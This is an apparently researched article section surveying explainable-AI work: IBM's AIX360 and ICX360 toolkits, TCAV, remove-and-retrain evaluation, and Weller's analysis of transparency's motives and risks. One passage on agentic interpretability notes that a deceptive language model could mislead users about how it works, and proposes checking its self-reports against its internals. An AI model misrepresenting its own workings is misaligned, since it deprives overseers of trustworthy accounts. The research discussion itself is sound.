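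All three did present work at the workshop series before IBM released AIX360. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019), a paper on TED, is the closest link to a toolkit method. Its authors, who include Dhurandhar, Varshney and Wei, presented it at the joint workshop two months before the release.

TED needs training data in which each example has a label and a reason. The simplest version treats each pair as one class, so "reject, too much debt" and "reject, short credit history" are different classes, and any ordinary classifier can learn them. Codella and colleagues tried more elaborate versions, including one that finds the training examples a neural network treats as most similar to a new case and combines their labels and reasons. Few datasets contain reasons, so the researchers used substitutes. For images of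 skin lesions, they used 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images by appearance.

This link is limited, because TED had already appeared at a conference on AI and ethics, and AIX360 contains the simple version, not the ones from the workshop. For the toolkit's TED example, IBM also wrote 25 rules about why employees leave and used them to generate records for 10,000 fictional employees. A classifier that does well on these data has recovered IBM's rules, which is much easier than learning how a human resources expert reasons.

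### Which workshop papers IBM cited

The 2019 toolkit paper cites the 2018 WHI proceedings only as a sign that research on interpretability was growing. It also cites a paper from the first WHI, Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), for the claim that new regulations require explanations. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation must at least show how the input features relate to the prediction.

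They also showed how a lender could discriminate between groups that were equally likely to repay. In their simulation, everyone had a 95% chance of repaying, but the lender approved only applicants whose estimated chance was above 90% even at the low end of the margin of error. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender had too little data on them to be confident and rejected them all.

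Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) disputed the legal claim, arguing in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. Arya and colleagues cite Goodman and Flaxman alongside another paper, in whose title Wachter and co-authors say that the right does not exist. They evidently used both as background on regulation, so the citation is weak evidence that the workshop paper influenced the toolkit.

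*Interpretable to Whom?*, a paper from the 2018 workshop, is much closer to the toolkit's main idea. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, and distinguished six roles. In their loan example, the lender and its developers are the *creators*, customer-facing staff are the *operators*, and senior staff who set policy are the *executors*. The applicant is the *decision-subject*, past customers whose data trained the model are the *data-subjects*, and regulators are the *examiners*. One person can have several roles.

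These roles can conflict. An applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will use the explanation to game the system. CEM, for example, could give Bob information that the bank would rather he didn't have. AIX360's taxonomy matches people with methods but doesn't address this conflict.

The toolkit's loan officer, applicant and executive closely resemble the roles in Tomsett and colleagues' workshop paper, but the 2019 paper doesn't cite it. It credits the idea of different "personas" to an article by Michael Hind, one of the toolkit's authors. Three of the workshop paper's five authors worked at IBM Research, so the idea could easily have spread within the company. Arya and colleagues cite the workshop paper in their later account of the toolkit's first two years. Their shorter 2020 description of the toolkit cites none of these WHI works.

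### Methods that appeared in both places

The two-level algorithms that Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov presented at WHI are a direct predecessor of the toolkit's rule learner, which outperformed them in IBM's tests. But Arya and colleagues cite the version from a signal-processing workshop later in 2016.

LIME's inventors also presented a paper at WHI, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), which argues for methods that explain any model by treating it as a black box. SHAP's inventors had a paper on tree-based models in the 2017 WHI proceedings, edited by Kim and colleagues. Neither paper introduced the method that IBM added to the toolkit, and both methods were popular enough for IBM to want them regardless of the workshop. Similarly, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the faithfulness metric at another conference in 2018, the year they presented a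 different paper at WHI.

ProtoDash draws more on the work of a WHI organizer, Been Kim. It generalizes "learn to criticize", a 2016 method by Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. That method picks prototypes, without weighting them, and "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim contributed this idea to AIX360 without being one of its authors, and the idea also came from a conference paper, not from the workshop.

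In its three papers on the toolkit, IBM does not credit the workshops with shaping it. The overlap is about what one would expect when members of one research group help run a workshop and build software in the same field.

### Uptake and case studies

Arya and colleagues report that AIX360 had 26,218 downloads from Python's package index by September 9, 2021, or about a thousand a month. These include repeat and automated downloads, so there were probably far fewer users. The toolkit's Slack workspace had 261 members. These figures are now five years old and don't show how many people still use the toolkit.

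IBM's most impressive case is the chip factory. The more accurate tree pointed to certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues say a 1% increase can be worth billions of dollars in this industry. But they don't describe a comparison group, so other changes at the factory could have contributed. The tree's improvement was also reported in the 2018 ProfWeight paper, before AIX360 existed, so it is evidence for the method but not for the effect of releasing the toolkit. The same is true of IBM's win in the 2018 FICO contest.

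CEM's success with misclassified complaints is hard to judge because IBM doesn't say how many explanations or experts the figures of 80% and 40% are based on. A reasonable-sounding explanation may also make people trust a mistake too readily. The experts said CEM showed most of the mistakes to be acceptable, but this was their impression, not a test of whether they had become better at spotting errors.

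A financial institution also used the toolkit to train its data scientists. They wanted to know which features mattered most overall, which ones drove a particular decision, what small change would reverse it, and whether similar inputs got the same result. AIX360 had a method for each question, but Arya and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit had inspired some of them, which makes the match less impressive.

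In September 2020 the LF AI & Data Foundation, which hosts open-source AI projects, accepted AIX360 as an incubator project. One outside researcher wrote a tool that turns numerical features into yes-or-no conditions for the rule learners, and by 2021 others were adding their own methods from four papers. IBM also built the toolkit into Cloud Pak for Data, one of its commercial products.

### From AIX360 to language models

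Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) introduced ICX360, a successor to AIX360 for large language models. Wei led the project with Ronny Luss, another AIX360 author. They thank Dhurandhar for testing the software and Varshney for supporting the project. The toolkit explains a model's response in terms of the prompt, including any documents the user supplied. Like AIX360, it separates methods that need only a model's outputs from methods that need access to its internals.

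MExGen, its attribution method, adapts LIME and SHAP to text. It removes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how much the response changes. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen calculates how likely the original response still is. Otherwise it compares the wording or meaning of the old and new responses. Testing every word of a long document would take a lot of computation, so MExGen can score whole sentences first and then break only some of them into phrases or words. For a summary of a news article, the user sees the article with the most influential passages highlighted.

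CELL, the contrastive method, changes a few words of the prompt until the response differs in a chosen way, for example by contradicting the original. In one demonstration, a model was prompted for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles and returned "Airline". CELL changed "way" to "price", and the model returned "$1,099". This took only ten calls to the model, but it explains very little, because the edit changed the question and the user still doesn't know why the model first returned "Airline".

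Both methods give local, post-hoc explanations, which were only one branch of AIX360's taxonomy. ICX360 has no counterpart to the short rules that Wei, Varshney and Malioutov developed, because a rule of six conditions cannot replace a large language model.

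## Been Kim on concepts and Adrian Weller on transparency

The IBM organizers mostly built methods that produce explanations. Kim did too, but she and Weller also worked on how to tell whether an explanation is good, which the toolkit's two metrics measure only in part.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need explaining, but a loan classifier does, because its designers can't write down a complete definition of fairness and check the classifier against it.

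They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and the real task. If an explanation should help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers measure whether the doctors diagnose it better. A useful baseline is how much an explanation from another person helps.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. For example, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output.
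- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. Researchers score explanations with a proxy, such as how few features they involve.

The first level gives the strongest evidence and takes the most work. A proxy takes little work to use, but someone first has to show with human experiments that it tracks what people understand. By this standard, FICO's contest was human-grounded, since the data scientists had to work out the model's predictions, and AIX360's faithfulness metric is a proxy. IBM's chip factory example comes closest to the first level.

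### Testing a network for concepts

A saliency map scores pixels, but people describe images in terms of things like stripes and wheels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how a network's predictions for a whole class depend on a concept the user chooses. It works on a finished network without retraining. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the user would:

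1. Collect images of striped things and a batch of random images. Thirty images of a concept are sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that the neurons in one chosen layer produce.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*.
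4. For each zebra photo, calculate whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra photos for which it would.

In symbols, step 4 multiplies two lists of numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · (concept activation vector)

TCAV score = (zebra photos with a sensitivity above 0) ÷ (all zebra photos)

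The gradient lists how fast the zebra score rises as each neuron's activation increases. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). One photo has a gradient of (2, −1), so its sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A second has a gradient of (−1, 0.5) and a sensitivity of −0.2. If three more photos have sensitivities of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.01, four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

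The score uses only the sign, so the photo at 0.01 counts as much as the one at 1.1. A concept that matters slightly for every zebra photo therefore scores higher than one that matters greatly for half of them.

Another problem is that any set of images yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time, and run a t-test on the scores. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, dots had a high score for zebras but failed this test. With 500 runs, though, even an average close to 0.5 can pass, so a concept that passes may have a weak effect.

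In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines and arms to dumbbells. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons and a racial group to ping-pong balls, although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender or race.

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photos with captions such as "cab" written on them, then tested the networks with the captions removed. If a network's accuracy held up, it had been relying on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty crowd workers who looked at saliency maps for the same task correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. But the workers rated only saliency maps, so the experiment is better evidence against those maps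 than evidence that people understand TCAV.

They also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 4, the signs doctors use scored high. At grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade also scored high, and the network often did mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give those aneurysms less weight. The result is promising, but it comes from one expert's reading and is not an application-grounded test.

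TCAV's biggest limitation is that users can find only what they think to test. They also have to choose the example images, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Kim co-authored, lists this among the known problems with concept vectors. A network may not represent a concept as a single direction, the direction may not match what people mean by the word, and it is hard to show that a concept causes a prediction. In March 2026, MIT News reported on an attempt to avoid the first limitation by using concepts a model has already learned instead of ones people chose in advance.

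### Removing features and retraining

Kim's paper at the 2018 WHI, written with three Google Brain colleagues, examined how to test methods that score each feature's importance. A common check is to delete the features with the highest scores and see how far the model's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the network wasn't trained on photos with most of their pixels blanked out, so its accuracy may fall because the photos differ from its training data rather than because the missing pixels mattered. AIX360's faithfulness metric is open to the same objection.

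Their alternative is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They replace the top-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average color, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The better a method is at finding important pixels, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. As a control, they also remove pixels at random.

A later revision of the paper covers three image collections: ImageNet (everyday objects), Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). The table shows accuracy after 90% of the pixels are removed, averaged over five newly trained networks. Lower accuracy indicates a better method.

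| How the pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| At random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

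The three standard methods, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both add noise to an image 15 times and calculate importance scores each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the scores, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

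When they removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images at random, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, compared with 63.5% with retraining. Most of the fall in the usual check, which skips retraining, therefore has little to do with which pixels are important.

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that the method explained, and the retrained network may use clues that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing. The retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), by another group, used a smaller dataset because retraining on ImageNet required too much. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test favors blurry importance maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so this bias may explain part of their lead.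 A poor ROAR result is a good reason to distrust a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is wrong about the original network.

### Teaching people what models have learned

TCAV starts with a concept that people already have. Kim has since worked on the reverse, teaching people concepts that only a model has. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a system that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. They looked for directions in its network that correspond to plans over several moves. They kept only the directions that helped another AI system learn and contained information missing from human games, then turned these into chess puzzles.

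In one puzzle, most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. Four grandmasters who had won world titles found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. This is encouraging, but four players is a small sample, and agreeing with AlphaZero doesn't necessarily mean winning more games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives broader evidence from Go, where human players have improved since the program AlphaGo's famous matches, partly by giving up traditional strategies.

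Language models make it possible to use words instead of the puzzles that suit grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide the world into different concepts and need new words for them. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. Using a new word for what a model treats as a "good" answer also reminds researchers that the model's concept of good may differ from their own.

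One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if you use enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that conversation would be hopeless if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. They acknowledge that having a word for something isn't the same as understanding it.

A result from their follow-up work, which John Hewitt describes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, shows how wide that gap can be. The researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked the model for synonyms. It gave "lack" as one, which looked like a mistake. But when they asked for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, the model returned little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The synonym described the model's behavior correctly, but a human reader could learn nothing from it. The researchers don't yet know when a model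 can describe a learned word correctly.

### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, go further and propose that the model should teach the user. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model helps the user understand how it works over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the user knows and offers help without waiting for the right question. A chess model, for instance, might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

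This would ease TCAV's main limitation, since the model could supply concepts that the user wouldn't have thought to test. It would also make evaluation harder, because the user's replies are part of the explanation and researchers can't score it with a proxy that leaves people out. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-in users during development. The final test would still be whether people can predict what the model will do in new cases or improve the model, or whether a chess player's rating goes up.

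Kim and colleagues say that the proposal is poorly suited to high-stakes safety work because a deceptive model could mislead the user. They add that even honest models often can't explain why they behave as they do. They suggest that researchers could alter a model's internals while questioning it and look for contradictions between its answers and what they observe. Their examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

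However, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of AI agents that investigate other models, reports that current tools for reading a model's internals gave these agents no clear advantage. This is a reason to take conversation seriously as a source of evidence, but a model's account of itself should still be checked against its behavior.

### Weller on who benefits from transparency

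An explanation can also mislead because of who provides it. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, a WHI paper that he later retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, separates an explanation's *audience* from its *beneficiary*. He lists eight purposes of transparency. Six of them generally help society, as long as the explanations are faithful:

- developers can debug a system;
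- users can predict what it will do;
- the public can learn its strengths and limits;
- a person can challenge a decision;
- an expert can trace what went wrong after a crash;
- testers can check safety.

The other two are to make users comfortable enough to keep using a product and to lead them to take some action, such as a purchase. In both cases the user is the audience, but the company that deployed the system benefits.

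Weller illustrates the danger with a 1978 experiment at a library copy machine. Researchers who asked to jump the line succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. This was a small favor, and people may be harder to satisfy when a bank turns them down. Still, the experiment suggests that a company could soothe users with an empty explanation. A company can also mislead users by choosing, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits it best.

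More information can do harm even when it is accurate and everyone has it. Weller's example is Braess's paradox, a result about traffic. In it, six cars each take one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a long road, which takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. With three cars on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

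Now the drivers learn of a shortcut that links the two narrow roads and takes 10 minutes plus one for every car on it. The first driver to switch would need only 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, so switching saves time. Traffic settles with two cars on each old route and two on the shortcut. Each narrow road then carries four cars, and every trip takes 92 minutes. No driver can save time by changing routes, even though every trip was shorter before they learned of the shortcut.

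Weller gives other cases in which transparency may backfire:

- **Gaming:** People who know all the details of a scoring system can exploit them.
- **Discrimination:** In a simulation of agents that could see each other's tribe, nearly all of them came to cooperate with their own tribe and cheat the others.
- **Trust:** In psychology experiments, lies that benefited the listener increased trust.
- **Safety:** Engineers who spend their time making a driverless car understandable may have less left to make it safe. Weller would prefer a less transparent car that kills far fewer people.

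Most of these examples don't involve explanations of machine learning models. They show that transparency can do harm, but not how often. With machine learning systems, the most serious worries are probably that people will game them or use true explanations selectively.

### Who uses explanations in practice

Weller then helped study who receives explanations in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organizations used them. The paper's acknowledgments include Dhurandhar, Varshney and Wei.

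The main users of the explanations were the engineers who built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Engineers used the explanations in five of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues summarize, and none of the eight was for the people affected by the decisions. The most common methods scored the importance of features, usually with Shapley values. No one reported deploying a global method. The paper's examples of such methods include TCAV, Kim's prototypes and IBM's ProfWeight. Most of the organizations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, so the sample may not represent companies in general.

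The interviews also suggest why explanations rarely reached the public. Some took too long to compute, some could leak private data, and many reflected accidental patterns that an expert had to catch first. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept picking out the same highly unusual customers.

Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues held a follow-up day-long workshop with 33 participants from five countries, described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020). Fifteen participants developed machine learning systems, nine were policymakers, six were legal experts and three were designers. The participants wanted explanations to include a measure of the model's uncertainty, and wanted users to be able to question and correct the model. One participant noted that officials who can't override a prediction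 grow skeptical of the whole system.

Participants also worried about what people would do with explanations. Suppose a patient learns from a model's explanation that her weight puts her at high risk. If she loses weight but still has high blood pressure, a model that doesn't take blood pressure into account will now underestimate her risk. In another example, rental applicants who know how the system works use an explanation to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants keep getting rejected. The workshop produced useful questions, but its four professional groups could only speak secondhand for patients and tenants.

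### Two tests of a good explanation

In 2017 Weller suggested measuring how much a person's performance on a task improves after a limited amount of explanation. For example, a beginner at chess who hears "try to control the center" should play better. This avoids having to measure understanding directly, and it amounts to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded level. Kim and colleagues suggested the same kind of measure in 2025, checking whether a chess player's rating rises.

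Kim's other tests relate more directly to the model. ROAR checks whether a method has found informative features, and predicting AlphaZero's moves checks whether a person has learned how it plays. A performance test alone can miss a mistaken account of the model, because the account may still contain good advice, and a loan officer may make better decisions for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

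Weller adds the question of whose performance should improve. If a bank judges explanations by how many rejected applicants remain customers, an empty but soothing explanation could score well. It would be better to test whether applicants can predict what would change the decision, and whether those who act on the explanation later get loans they can repay.
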